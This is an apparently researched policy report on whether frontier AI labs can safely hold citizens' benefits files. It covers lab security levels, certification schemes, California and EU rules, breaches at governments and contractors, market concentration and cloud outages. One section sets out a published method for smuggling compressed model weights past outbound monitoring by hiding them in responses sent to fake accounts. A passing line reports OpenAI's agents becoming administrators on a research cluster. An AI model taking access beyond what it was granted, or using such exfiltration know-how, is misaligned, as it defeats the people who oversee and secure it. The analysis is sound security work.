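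Still, the scores matter to a government because a customer can hold a lab only to what it has written down. xAI's zero is striking because the Pentagon has accredited Grok for Government at Impact Level 5, so Pentagon assessors must have seen more than xAI has published, which a state benefits office can't do. The team also found that only Anthropic and OpenAI described any substantial plan for outsiders to verify their protection against theft, and each scored 25% for it.

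### What outsiders estimate

In 2024 the consulting firm Gladstone AI, in coordination with the US State Department, spoke to insiders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other labs. According to The Washington Times (2024), Gladstone described staff who worked on their laptops at Starbucks and people who ran experiments with models on laptops without proper supervision. Gladstone called some of the labs' own assessments "totally untethered to reality". It wouldn't say which lab had which problem, to protect its sources. The State Department noted that the findings did not represent the government's view, and Google DeepMind replied that it takes security seriously.

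A year later, labs' security was somewhat better. In *Security*, a talk to AI researchers and policymakers, Thiergart (2025) informally estimated that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, and that a few may have begun some SL4 work. Thiergart co-leads a group of about 40 people from across the industry who are working on SL5, so she had good access to the people who would know. But she stressed that no lab had publicly stated its level and that some were still much weaker. She also said that researchers sometimes kept weights on their own laptops, which would fail even SL2.

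In 2026 the essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the frontier companies at roughly SL3 but cited no assessment to support this. Its most specific evidence is that Anthropic uses a few measures close to SL4, such as the list of permitted programs, and limits outgoing traffic in its network, although SL4 would require limits in hardware. OpenAI may be doing something similar but has published less about it.

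Anthropic's protection of its model weights seems roughly consistent with RAND's Security Level 3 (SL3), except against insiders. SL3 is supposed to stop insiders, but Anthropic excludes sophisticated ones from the threats it claims to protect against. SL3 also requires suppliers to be about as secure as the lab. According to Anthropic's risk report, contractors gained unauthorised access to Mythos in April by exploiting a flaw in a data-collection platform to get a working key, which left the model accessible for about two weeks. The evidence is thinner for OpenAI, Google and xAI, so an agency should treat an SL3 rating for them as a guess.

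The three estimates also can't show how much the labs have improved, because they come from different people with different sources, and none of those people published a method that others could repeat. The estimates don't cover the whole company, either. Cathedral reached Anthropic's internal records but not its weights, so a lab could well protect its weights at SL3 and keep its business records in much weaker systems.

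### Has anyone stolen a frontier model?

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review backed by governments, there was no confirmed public case of anyone stealing model weights as of December 2025, and none appears to have become public since. But weights have leaked. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked permanently, citing Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. In both cases, the company had given copies to outsiders, and a recipient passed the model on.

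Rivals can also imitate a model by training their own on its answers, which is called distillation. This doesn't require a break-in or give them the model's weights. Just Security points out that it is hard for outsiders to measure how much a rival gains from it. When a lab complains that Chinese companies are "stealing" its model, it may mean distillation, which is poor evidence of how well the lab guards its servers.

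The lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence that labs are secure. Several national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the most serious state attacks they knew of had never become public, and skilled intruders often stay hidden for years. A spy service that had stolen a model would also have good reason not to publish one that resembled it. Yet Gladstone heard about a lab security official who wasn't worried about Chinese theft because no Chinese model resembled the lab's own.

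The record is better evidence about criminals than about foreign spies. A gang that stole a leading model would probably try to sell it or demand a ransom, and either would be hard to keep quiet. So the labs may well be keeping criminals away from their weights, but nobody outside the labs can tell whether a foreign intelligence service has already stolen them.

### Why protecting weights does not protect records

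Some of the best defences for weights depend on their size. A large model takes up terabytes, so a lab can limit how much data leaves its servers and make a theft painfully slow. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, worked out how slow. Their attacker has already broken into a server that runs the model but can't carry anything out of the building. Because the lab inspects outgoing traffic, the attacker opens fake customer accounts and hides pieces of the weights in the answers that they receive. The theft then takes T days:

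T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

M is the size of the model in bits, and c is the fraction that remains after compression. N is the number of fake accounts, E is the number of bits each account receives per day, and s is the share of those bits that can carry hidden data.

Brown and colleagues applied this to a 3.6-terabyte model, with 1.8 trillion parameters of 16 bits each, which is about the size they assumed for GPT-4. They allowed the attacker up to 200,000 accounts and a hidden share of one tenth. If each account receives ten pages of text a day, the theft takes 6,000 days. Compressing the model to 1/32 of its size first reduces this to 188 days. If the chance of detection is 0.1% each day, compression raises the attacker's chance of finishing unnoticed from about 0.25% to 83%.

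Brown and colleagues report compressing models by 16 times or more with little loss of quality. Compression on that scale is new. Companies usually compress models by up to four times, because they need the result to run efficiently. A thief can compress a model further and recover lost quality later with some extra training.

The evidence for this is weaker than the headline suggests. On a small open model, Qwen2-1.5B, the researchers reduced each parameter from 16 bits to 1.15, which is closer to 14 times than 16, and its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 56.5 to 54.9. On the larger Qwen2-7B, compressing the model about ten times cut the score from 70.5 to 48.5, although they used far less training to repair it. They also suggest that a 70-billion-parameter model might shrink 160 times, but they checked only how closely the weights matched, not whether the model still worked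 well. Nobody has shown that a frontier model would still work well after this much compression. Even so, a lab that relies on its model's size to slow down a theft has less time to detect one than it thought.

Customers' records are so small that their size hardly protects them from theft. Ten million records of 2 kilobytes each take up 20 gigabytes, a fiftieth of a one-terabyte model. Even compressed by a factor of 16, the model would be about three times as large as the records. The table applies the formula to theft of the model and theft of records, with the same limits on outgoing traffic. The 8,000 files are roughly what a provider would hold for Dana's office if it kept prompts for 30 days.

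| What the thief takes | Size | Days if accounts receive only text | Time if they also receive an image a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 3.6 terabytes | 6,000 | 118 days |
| The model, compressed 32 times | 113 gigabytes | 188 | Under 4 days |
| Ten million short records | 20 gigabytes | 33 | 16 hours |
| A log of 8,000 short files | 16 megabytes | Less than 1 (about 40 minutes) | Under a minute |

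Scanned letters would be larger than 2 kilobytes, so a real log might take longer, but a thief could compress the text or take only the useful files. Brown and colleagues also mention in passing that the volume of data makes weights harder to steal than individual customers' information.

Weights are also easier to protect because hardly anyone needs to read them. RAND recommends that staff use a model only through narrow software that doesn't let them copy it. Dana's file is useful only if the model and the caseworker can read it, and sometimes a reviewer at the lab has to read it too. An insider who reads it can remember Dana's diagnosis without copying anything. The file therefore has more in common with a lab's research secrets, which people can pass on in a short conversation or read off a screen, as RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* describes.

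Some of the measures that protect model weights also help protect customer data. Hardware keys, separated networks and approval by a second person hinder any intruder, and the access that Anthropic has been cutting back since April included access to customer data. An agency should ask whether each control covers the systems that hold prompts. It can't use RAND's security levels to find out, because RAND limited them to the theft of weights and excluded other data, tampering and outages.

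### What the certificates examine

Certificates come closer to what an agency needs, because an outside party has examined a service that handles customers' data. The certificates work in quite different ways.

| Scheme | Who examines | What they examine |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | An accounting firm | Whether a company's controls meet US accountants' criteria for security and, if the company chooses, for confidentiality, privacy and other matters |
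| ISO 27001 | An accredited certification body | Whether the company has a working system for managing security risks |
| FedRAMP | An independent assessor, for the US government | Whether a cloud service has the controls that its grade requires |
| US defence impact levels | The Pentagon, building on FedRAMP | Whether a cloud service is suitable for data of a given sensitivity |
| IRAP | An assessor endorsed by the Australian Signals Directorate | How a system compares with the Australian government's security manual |
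| C5 | An independent auditor | Whether a cloud service meets criteria set by Germany's cyber security agency |

A SOC 2 Type 1 report covers the design of a company's security controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report tests whether they worked over a period of months. Type 2 is much stronger evidence, since a well-designed control can still be switched off, as Anthropic's biology filters were. ISO 27001 mainly covers how a company manages security. The company decides which parts of its business to include and explains which of the standard's controls it has left out, so the certificate means little without the documents that record these choices.

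FedRAMP's newer route, 20x, replaces much of the long written description with automated checks and doesn't require a company to find an agency sponsor first. These checks can run continuously, so they should catch a bad setting sooner than a yearly visit would. They work less well for things a machine can't easily read, such as whether a reviewer had a proper reason to open a file.

The Pentagon's levels go up to Impact Level 6, for secret data. An IRAP assessor describes which security controls are in place and which are missing, without giving a pass or fail, and each agency decides whether to accept the risk. C5 also requires the provider to disclose where it processes data and which country's laws apply, which is useful to a European government buying from an American company.

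OpenAI and Anthropic both advertise SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates for their business services. The government editions of Claude, ChatGPT and Grok have a FedRAMP or Impact Level 5 authorisation. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have IRAP and C5 reports for their clouds, but an agency has to check whether the report covers the service that runs the model. None of these assessments carries over to another product from the same company, so the authorisation of ChatGPT FedRAMP does not cover a caseworker who uses an ordinary ChatGPT account.

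Each of these schemes has a limited scope, and several of the labs' failures probably fell outside it. An assessor of ChatGPT's hosting would not normally examine the research cluster where OpenAI's agents became administrators in July, or the public forum through which Hacktron got in. A SOC 2 report can leave out a supplier's controls, in which case the reader needs the supplier's own report. An assessor may also find every login and encryption key in order without testing the model against prompt injection.

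Certification under these schemes also doesn't show which attackers a service would stop. RAND lists FedRAMP High as one of dozens of requirements for SL4, which also includes everything in SL1 to SL3, so a "High" grade doesn't mean that a service is safe from foreign intelligence. The allegations about LiteLLM's certificates also suggest that a certificate is only as reliable as its auditor.

### What California and the EU require

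California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI both address security at frontier labs. They were written mainly to prevent catastrophes, so they protect the public from dangerous models more than customers from leaks.

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a policy on catastrophic risks, including how they protect the weights of unreleased models. The law doesn't set a minimum standard. A company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own policy, which gives it some reason to keep its promises vague. According to Stelling and colleagues, it isn't yet clear what would count as a violation.

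Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. The definition is so narrow that even the theft of model weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. A leak of prompts does not count on its own, however many people it affects. The Medicare intrusion probably wouldn't qualify either, and if it had, the law would have required OpenAI to report it to California, not to the Australian government.

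The EU code is voluntary but goes further, and companies that sign it can use it to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. They give their safety policies to the EU's AI Office and set a goal of protecting against at least insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state. That goal is close to RAND's SL3. Signatories must also report a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model, such as the theft of its weights, within five days. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

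A large theft of prompts might count as a serious breach under the code, but the lab would report it to the AI Office, not to the benefits office or the applicant. In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects someone in Dana's position more directly than either of the rules written for frontier AI. It requires a company that handles personal data for a customer to tell that customer of a breach without undue delay, and the customer then normally has 72 hours to tell the regulator.

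### Who could check the labs properly?

No established method exists for auditing the security of a whole AI company. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society what the field most needs. Protocols for assessing and auditing AI companies came seventh in importance among the priorities, which means that these experts regard such audits as work still to do.

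Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security assessments to AI labs and governments and would benefit from more demand for them. The paper discloses this, and RAND had independent reviewers check it for bias. The conclusion also fits the rest of the evidence, since nobody would have to estimate the labs' security level from blog posts and leaked documents if a standard audit existed.

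In another study, RAND examined how the nuclear, chemical and health care industries enforce security rules, and found that a working system needs an institution with the capacity to lead, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance, and penalties. FedRAMP has most of these for hosting a government product. SB 53 has penalties, but it lets each lab write its own requirements and doesn't provide for on-site inspections. For the parts of a lab that a certificate doesn't cover, a government still relies mostly on the lab's own claims.

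## Are the alternatives any safer?

If Dana Reyes's caseworker never sends her file to a lab, it is still stored somewhere else, perhaps in the government's own systems, with a contractor that helps run the benefits programme, or with a smaller AI company whose model the office uses instead. A lab's security failures are a reason to avoid it only if the file would be safer in one of those places. Governments and their contractors have each lost far more personal data than any lab is known to have lost.

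### Government systems

In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which keeps records on federal staff, disclosed that intruders had stolen the personnel records of 4.2 million people and background investigations covering 21.5 million. Some people were in both sets, so the total was 22.1 million, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The intruders had been in the background-investigation system for most of a year, according to Federal News Network's *21.5 million people impacted by breach of OPM’s background investigation databases*.

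The background files contained Social Security numbers, notes from investigators' interviews and about 1.1 million people's fingerprints. Of those affected, 1.8 million had never applied for a background investigation and were mostly the spouses or partners of people who had, according to an OPM statement archived by CHDS, a homeland security school. These records would be very useful to a foreign intelligence service, and the breach did not involve an AI lab.

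That theft is now more than ten years old, but recent audits aren't very reassuring. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has listed information security as a high-risk area across the government since 1997. In November 2026 it reviewed 22 civilian agencies' plans for "zero trust", in which a network checks every user and device each time instead of trusting whatever is already inside. According to GAO's *Cybersecurity*, only five agencies had addressed all the federal guidance it examined. Some of the others had not fully identified the users and equipment on their systems.

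GAO examined plans, so the result doesn't show how easily an attacker could get into the other 17 agencies. The day after the audit came out, an official at CISA, the US civilian cyber security agency, said that 90% of the large agencies had begun to put zero trust in place but now had to prove it was reducing risk, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Official*.

A good plan is also weak evidence of good practice. *Just 5 agencies have fully adopted federal zero-trust measures, GAO finds* (Bracken, 2026) lists the Department of Veterans Affairs among the five. Yet GAO's June audit, *Cybersecurity* (2026), recommended that the department collect and review audit logs for both of the cloud systems GAO examined there. Across four agencies, GAO found full continuous monitoring for only three of eight cloud systems. An agency that doesn't read its existing providers' security reports will probably not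 supervise a lab much better.

The Social Security Administration was another of the five. In March 2026 its inspector general was reviewing a complaint that a former employee of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, may have misused its data. A whistleblower alleged that a former DOGE engineer had claimed to have kept copies of databases covering almost every living American, at least one of them on a thumb drive. The agency says everyone named has denied the allegation, and the Washington Post could not verify it, according to NPR's *The government is investigating new claims that DOGE misused Social Security data* (2026).

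The allegation may well be false, but there is firmer evidence of a smaller lapse at the Treasury. GAO's *DOGE* (2026) reports that the Treasury's DOGE team had broad access to three payment systems before access controls were fully in place, and that one member failed to secure information properly. Zero trust does little to stop people whose superiors have authorized their access.

Running a model in-house would not remove these problems. MeriTalk's *GAO Asks Congress to Revisit Federal Data Center Law* reports that GAO found only four of the 21 agencies with data centres had fully addressed the federal requirements for information and physical security, and only two had fully addressed those for availability. All these audits cover federal agencies, so they are only indirect evidence about the state office that holds Dana's file. That office probably has fewer security staff than a federal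 department.

### Microsoft's stolen key

In May and June 2023, Storm-0558, a hacking group that investigators link to the Chinese government, broke into the Microsoft-hosted mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. These details come from the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and private experts that investigated major incidents.

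Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted business email service, admits anyone who presents a valid token, a digital pass that Microsoft signs with a secret key. Storm-0558 had obtained a key from 2016 and could sign its own tokens. That key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw made Exchange Online accept it too. The key and the flaw together let the group open essentially any Exchange Online account in the world.

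Microsoft had intended to retire the key in March 2021. It replaced these keys by hand but stopped that year after the process contributed to a major outage. Nothing alerted staff that an old key was still active. Microsoft investigated 46 theories about the theft, but by the end of the Board's review, the company still did not know how or when the group had obtained the key.

The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate and needed an overhaul. Other cloud companies had controls that Microsoft lacked. Microsoft did not detect the theft on its own. The State Department noticed it using a log available only to customers who paid for a premium licence.

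Microsoft's public explanation was also wrong. In September 2023 it published a likely cause, and soon afterwards it realised that it had no evidence for it. It did not correct the statement until March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board. Anthropic's mistaken account of its models' intrusions lasted about two months. Explaining an incident too early and too confidently is therefore not unique to AI companies, and Microsoft took longer than Anthropic to correct itself.

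The Microsoft case suggests that an agency might not escape the labs' weaknesses by choosing an established company. An agency that buys OpenAI's models through Microsoft relies on the security of both. However, the Board interviewed 20 organisations and published its findings in detail, and no outside body has yet published an investigation of that depth into a frontier lab. The public may therefore know more about Microsoft's faults than about OpenAI's only because Microsoft has been investigated more thoroughly.

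### Conduent's citizen records

Conduent is closer to Dana's situation. According to The Record, it has dozens of contracts with US states for programmes such as food assistance, child support and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. It opens mail and processes documents, which is much of what a caseworker might ask a model to do.

Someone got into Conduent's network around October 21, 2024, and the company did not discover the breach until January 13, 2025. The stolen files held names, Social Security numbers, health insurance details and medical information. A criminal group called SafePay claimed to have taken 8.5 terabytes. The breach affected about 62 million people, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Conduent Agrees to Pay $80m to Settle Data Breach Class Action*.

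That number took a long time to emerge. Conduent began notifying individuals in October 2025, nine months after it found the intrusion, when the public estimate was just over 10 million. By February 2026 the count had passed 25 million, and Conduent expected to finish sending notices in April. It blamed the delay on having to identify personal information in complicated files, according to Fox Business' *Data breach exposes personal data of 25M Americans*. OpenAI was quicker, telling Australia about the Medicare intrusion after 29 days of checking, although it had far less stolen material to examine, if any.

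Conduent denies fault and said in early 2026 that it had no evidence of misuse. The proposed $80 million settlement comes to $1.29 per person before lawyers' fees, and in October a judge asked for more material before considering preliminary approval (Woolston, 2026, *More Info Needed To Back Up Conduent $80M Breach Deal*). Most of the people affected had probably never heard of the company. Conduent's *Notice of Data Incident* (2026) explained that it held their data because it provided services to a client.

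### Smaller AI companies

A smaller AI company is probably the worst of the three alternatives for Dana's file, at least if its security resembles that of the hosts where Dragos found thieves nobody had noticed. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, have detected some intrusions into their office systems. A smaller company holds fewer records and may interest spies less, but criminals who want free computing power will attack it anyway.

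A large breach may also put a small company out of business. MediSecure, an Australian electronic prescription service, went into administration after losing data on about 12.9 million people. When a company fails this way, its customers may struggle to find out what data it lost.

### Australia's largest breaches

The intrusion into the old Medicare portal became international news, but breaches at ordinary Australian companies had already exposed the data of millions of people. The figures below come from Cyprus Mail.

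| Company | Reported | What the breach exposed | Number affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optus, mobile operator | September 2022 | Addresses, driving licence and passport numbers | 9.5 million customers |
| MyDeal, online retailer | October 2022 | Email addresses, phone numbers, delivery addresses | About 2.2 million customers |
| Medibank, health insurer | November 2022 | Personal and health claims data | About 9.7 million current and former customers |
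| Latitude, lender | March 2023 | Customer records, including driving licence numbers | 7.9 million licence numbers |
| MediSecure, prescription service | May 2024 | Personal and health information | About 12.9 million people |
| Qantas, airline | July 2025 | Personal data on an outside company's platform | 5.7 million customers |
| Origin Energy | August 2026 | Credit card and bank account details | About 900,000 current and former customers |

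These numbers add up to almost 49 million in a country of 27 million, so many Australians must have been in more than one of the breaches. Someone whose address has leaked three times loses little when it leaks again. But leaking a new diagnosis or a change in income would expose something that earlier breaches did not, and a benefits office collects that sort of information.

### Why incident counts can't rank providers

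AI labs' smaller known losses don't show that they are safer than insurers and airlines, because the number of breaches the public knows about depends on how many happened, what share the company detected and what share of those it disclosed. Suppose one company has 10 breaches, detects 80% of them and discloses 90% of those it detects. It will report about seven. A company that has 20 breaches, detects 30% of them and discloses 30% of those it detects will report about two, so it will look safer despite having twice as many breaches.

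In 2009, hackers from China broke into Google and more than two dozen other companies. Google was the only one that confirmed it was a victim, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board. Ranking those companies for security by the breaches they admitted would have put Google last, even though it was probably the most honest.

A company's security record can depend as much on whether intrusions are detected as on whether the company reports them honestly. If the State Department had not paid for the better log, the Microsoft intrusion might have continued much longer, and Microsoft's record would have looked cleaner. A lab that never searches for intrusions can truthfully report that it knows of none, and a search can still miss some, as Anthropic's first search missed one of its four.

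A report of no incidents may also be impossible to check. Two US agencies told GAO that their DOGE teams had caused no security or privacy incidents, but GAO could not verify this because the agencies did not give it access to incident-tracking systems, according to MeriTalk's *GAO*.

Companies also differ in size and in who wants to attack them. Microsoft has more than a billion customers and holds diplomats' emails, so a foreign intelligence service will try much harder to breach it than a small software firm. The labs may be becoming similar targets as governments send them more data, and most of their security record dates from when they held less of it.

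The labs' record is also short. Nobody has publicly confirmed a bulk theft of business customers' prompts from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, but each has sold to businesses for only roughly three years, a total of nine company-years. Even if each company had a one-in-five chance of such a theft every year, the chance of no thefts in nine company-years would be about 13% (0.8⁹). The comparison with the public record assumes that every theft would have come to light, which is generous to the labs.

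A fair comparison would need a rate:

rate = records exposed ÷ (records held × years held)

Suppose a large provider holds 50 million records for two years and exposes one million of them. Its exposure rate is 1% a year. A small provider that holds one million records for one year and exposes 100,000 has a rate of 10% a year, although it has a tenth as many victims. Nobody can calculate this rate for the labs, because they don't publish how many citizens' records they hold.

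Even that rate would be misleading unless every provider used the same definition of an incident and reported the sensitivity of the data, when each intrusion began, and who noticed it and when. An independent body would also need to estimate how many intrusions each provider misses, for instance by staging the same break-in at all of them and counting how many raise an alarm. Because one breach the size of Conduent's can outweigh everything else, the comparison would need many providers over many years. Until someone collects such data, an agency can learn more from how a provider handled particular failures than from how many it had.

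### The lab's copy is usually an extra one

Even a reliable ranking would answer only part of the question, because an agency that sends a file to a lab rarely deletes its own copy. Dana's file stays in the state's case system, and the lab becomes a second place to steal it from. The agency should usually compare the risk of theft from either the existing system or the lab with the risk from the existing system alone.

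Suppose the state's system has a 5% chance of a breach each year and the lab has a 1% chance. If the two are independent, adding the lab raises the yearly chance of at least one breach from 5% to 5.95%, or 1 − (0.95 × 0.99), even though the lab is only one-fifth as likely to be breached as the state's system.

How much this matters depends on what the lab holds. If the state has 500,000 files and a 5% chance each year of a breach that exposes all of them, the expected loss from its own system is 25,000 files a year. A lab that keeps only a month's prompts holds about 8,000 of those files, so its 1% risk adds an expected loss of 80. A thief who stayed inside the lab for a year and copied every prompt could collect 100,000 files, which would raise the expected extra loss to 1,000. If the agency connects the model to its whole database, a breach at the lab could expose all 500,000 files, and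 the expected extra loss is 5,000. These percentages are invented. The agency controls the connection and has some say over how long the lab keeps prompts, and both can matter more than a modest difference in security between two labs.

Sometimes the lab's copy of the data replaces a riskier one. If caseworkers are already pasting files into personal chatbot accounts, an enterprise contract may well reduce the risk. So may replacing a document-processing contractor with the model. If the contractor's yearly risk is 3%, the combined risk from the contractor and the state's system would be 7.85%, and replacing the contractor with the lab would lower it to 5.95%.

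That improvement depends on the contractor deleting its copies, including backups. Thieves stole complex backup files containing the data of about 40 million of the people in the Conduent settlement, though these files were harder for them to read.

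## How does concentration create single points of failure?

A benefits office that compares a lab with its own systems considers only the risk to its own files, and has little reason to ask which lab the tax authority or the health department uses. If they all use the same one, that lab is a single point of failure, a component whose failure stops or exposes everything that depends on it. A government can create a single point of failure without deciding to, because only a few firms sell each of the things an AI service needs.

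### The layers under an AI service

A caseworker's request depends on the lab, the cloud company and the firms that carry the traffic between them. It also depends on the chip makers that supply the processors, the data centres that house them and the identity service that checks her login.

*The Great Recentralization*, an essay on a personal website, collects rough estimates of market shares for chips and cloud computing. ICAEW (2025), a professional body for accountants, puts the cloud market share of Amazon's AWS at about a third, which is consistent with those estimates. The web traffic share comes from SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025), and the model share comes from a survey by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures (2025).

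| Layer | Largest firms | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making the most advanced chips | TSMC | About 90% | *The Great Recentralization* |
| Selling AI chips | Nvidia | About 80% of revenue | *The Great Recentralization* |
| Cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | 63% together | *The Great Recentralization* |
| Carrying web traffic | Cloudflare | About 20% of websites | SiliconANGLE |
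| Access to models for business | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | 88% of spending together | Menlo Ventures |

Data centres are harder to divide by owner. *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) puts US companies' spending on them in 2026 at about $750 billion, and the largest cloud companies account for much of it.

A high market share is more dangerous in some layers than in others. If TSMC stopped production, labs would struggle to expand, but their existing machines would keep running, and TSMC doesn't hold anybody's records. A cloud company can stop an agency's work in seconds and may also hold its data. Market share hardly matters for identity services, because an agency usually has one main login system and everything behind it depends on it, as the theft of Microsoft's key in 2023 showed.

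Open-weight models reduce dependence on labs but not on the other layers. As sarahbmyers points out in *Why the security monopoly model doesn't work for AI*, big technology companies still control the computing power even when the weights are free. An agency that downloads a model and runs it on a rented Amazon server still depends on Amazon.

The US government may not know how exposed it is. It has not formally recognised AI as critical infrastructure, and *The Invisible Backbone* (2026), by the American AI policy group ARI, warns that the sector therefore lacks the asset mapping and information sharing that recognition would bring.

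### How concentrated is the market for models?

Menlo's survey gives Anthropic 40% of business spending on model access, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Economists often summarise such shares with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which squares each firm's percentage and adds up the results:

40² + 27² + 21² = 1,600 + 729 + 441 = 2,770

A monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal firms score 1,000. Squaring gives large firms more weight, so the remaining 12% of the market would add only 144 if one firm had all of it and almost nothing if hundreds of firms shared it. The true figure is therefore between 2,770 and 2,914, about the same as for a market of three or four equal firms. In their 2023 merger guidelines, US regulators classify any market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

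Menlo has a stake in the result because it has invested substantially in Anthropic, according to TechBriefly (2025). The main rival survey comes from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which has a similar stake as an investor in OpenAI, according to The Korea Times' *Trump's tech ties blamed for AI inaction by MAGA Republicans, Democrats* (2026). That survey gives OpenAI about 56% of spending, which alone would contribute 3,136 to the index. The technology chiefs surveyed expected OpenAI to have 53% in 2026 and Anthropic and Google 18% each, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality*. Those shares give an index of at least 3,457.

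Each investor found that the company it had invested in was ahead, so neither survey is good evidence of who leads. But in both surveys three labs have almost 90% of the market, and neither investor has an obvious reason to exaggerate that. Government use may be at least as concentrated, since OpenAI's large share of the uses in the 2025 federal inventories would give a concentration index of around 3,400.

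The index counts OpenAI and Anthropic as separate firms even when both run on the same cloud, so it understates how much could fail at once.

### Outages that stopped many services together

On the night of October 19 to 20, 2025, a fault in Amazon's data centres in Northern Virginia caused a disruption that lasted about fourteen and a half hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the disruption to the software that maintains the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a database on which many other Amazon services rely. Amazon runs three independent copies of this software so that the others can carry on if one fails. One copy was running unusually slowly and overwrote the current list of addresses with an old one. Another copy then deleted that list because it was out of date. This left DynamoDB with no address, and the software could not repair the damage itself.

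Engineers restored the addresses in just over two and a half hours, but by then the outage had caused other systems to fail. The system that starts new virtual servers had lost its connections to many of its machines, and it became so overloaded trying to reconnect that it made no progress. Amazon had no established procedure for this, and new servers did not start normally again until the following afternoon.

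The failure also spread beyond Virginia. Some customers could not log in to Amazon's management console in other regions for about an hour and a half. Customers also could not open support cases for almost three hours.

In Britain, the outage began in the morning and affected the Home Office, the driver licensing agency, the benefits department and the tax authority (HMRC), according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Amazon Web Services* (2025). From about 9:30 a.m., people who tried to log in to file a tax return got an error message, as Scott (2025) reported in *What does the AWS outage mean for Making Tax Digital?* A similar outage will do more harm once businesses have no offline way to deal with their taxes, which Scott warned would happen soon.

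The British Treasury had been able to designate AWS a critical supplier to the financial sector since January 2025, but had not done so by the time of the AWS outage, according to Computer Weekly. Microsoft's cloud failed the following week, and Heathrow Airport and the bank NatWest were reportedly among those affected, according to PublicTechnology. An organisation that could switch between Amazon and Microsoft might have kept working through both outages.

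Cloudflare's network failed on November 18, 2025. An engineer's change to database permissions had caused a query to return duplicate entries, which doubled the size of a file that Cloudflare uses to detect automated visitors. The software that directs traffic had a fixed limit on the number of entries and crashed when the file exceeded it. Cloudflare (2025) says its staff first suspected an attack. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours, and everything worked after almost six. SiliconANGLE reported that ChatGPT, Claude and the website of New Jersey's public transport system had problems. An agency with contracts for both ChatGPT and Claude could have lost both that day, although neither lab's models had failed. Cloudflare had another outage on December 5, according to ThousandEyes.

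Both companies had plenty of spare equipment, the usual protection against a broken machine. It didn't help, because Cloudflare sent the same faulty file to its whole network, and Amazon's fault arose from how its spare copies interacted.

### The labs' own outages in 2026

ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed on the morning of September 3, 2026. Grok was down for three hours and 37 minutes. eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* reports that ChatGPT's outage began at 10:43 a.m. Eastern time and that all three companies had restored service by 1:07 p.m. Claude's API also failed, which could have disrupted products that other companies had built on it. News reports mention coding and workplace tools but do not name a public service that stopped.

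OpenAI blamed a routing error. Microsoft's Azure cloud was also having trouble that morning, which led to speculation that it had caused all three outages, according to dpa-AFX's *ChatGPT, Claude And Grok Hit Outages At The Same Time* (2026). But Notebookcheck found no entry in Microsoft's incident history for the Azure region many people suspected. A shared cause is plausible, since three large services seldom fail within hours of each other by chance, but nobody has established one.

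Shorter failures are common. The Claude website was available 99.4% of the time over 90 days, which Notebookcheck converts to about 13 hours of downtime. Demand is part of the reason. Users' complaints about Claude almost tripled between February and March 2026, and they clustered around surges in use and new releases, according to ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*. But typical daily complaints about ChatGPT fell by almost half in the year to April 2026.

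A login failure can also cut users off from a model that is still working. During one Claude outage, Anthropic got most existing chats running again while a second fault still blocked sign-ins. It advised people who were already logged in not to sign out, according to Digital Trends' *Anthropic’s Claude is having a major breakdown today*.

A benefits office can tolerate thirteen hours of downtime in a quarter if its caseworkers can still read the files themselves. The downtime is a much bigger problem if the state has cut caseworkers because the model does the reading, since people like Dana Reyes still have rent due on the same day.

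### Why two labs on one cloud are not independent

Many organisations already buy from more than one lab. In a16z's survey, 78% of large companies used OpenAI's models in production and 44% used Anthropic's, so at least 22% used both. Having a second lab can protect a company from an outage at the first, unless the outage affects something both services depend on.

Suppose each of two services is down 0.5% of the time, which is close to the figure for Claude's website. Over 90 days, each would be down for almost 11 hours. If their failures are independent, both would be down at the same time for 0.005 × 0.005 × 129,600 minutes, or about three minutes.

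Suppose the two services run on one cloud, which is down 0.2% of the time, and that these outages account for part of each service's 0.5% downtime. Both services fail whenever the cloud does, so they will be down together for about four hours and 20 minutes. That is 80 times as long as before, even though each service is just as reliable.

An agency that buys two AI models could easily end up depending on one cloud provider for both by accident. Amazon rents out both Claude and OpenAI's models, and an agency that gets both from Amazon may have them in the same region behind the same login. An intruder who takes over the agency's cloud account may then get the prompts to both models. Even if the agency buys directly from OpenAI, the model may be running on Amazon's machines, because Amazon is one of OpenAI's cloud suppliers.

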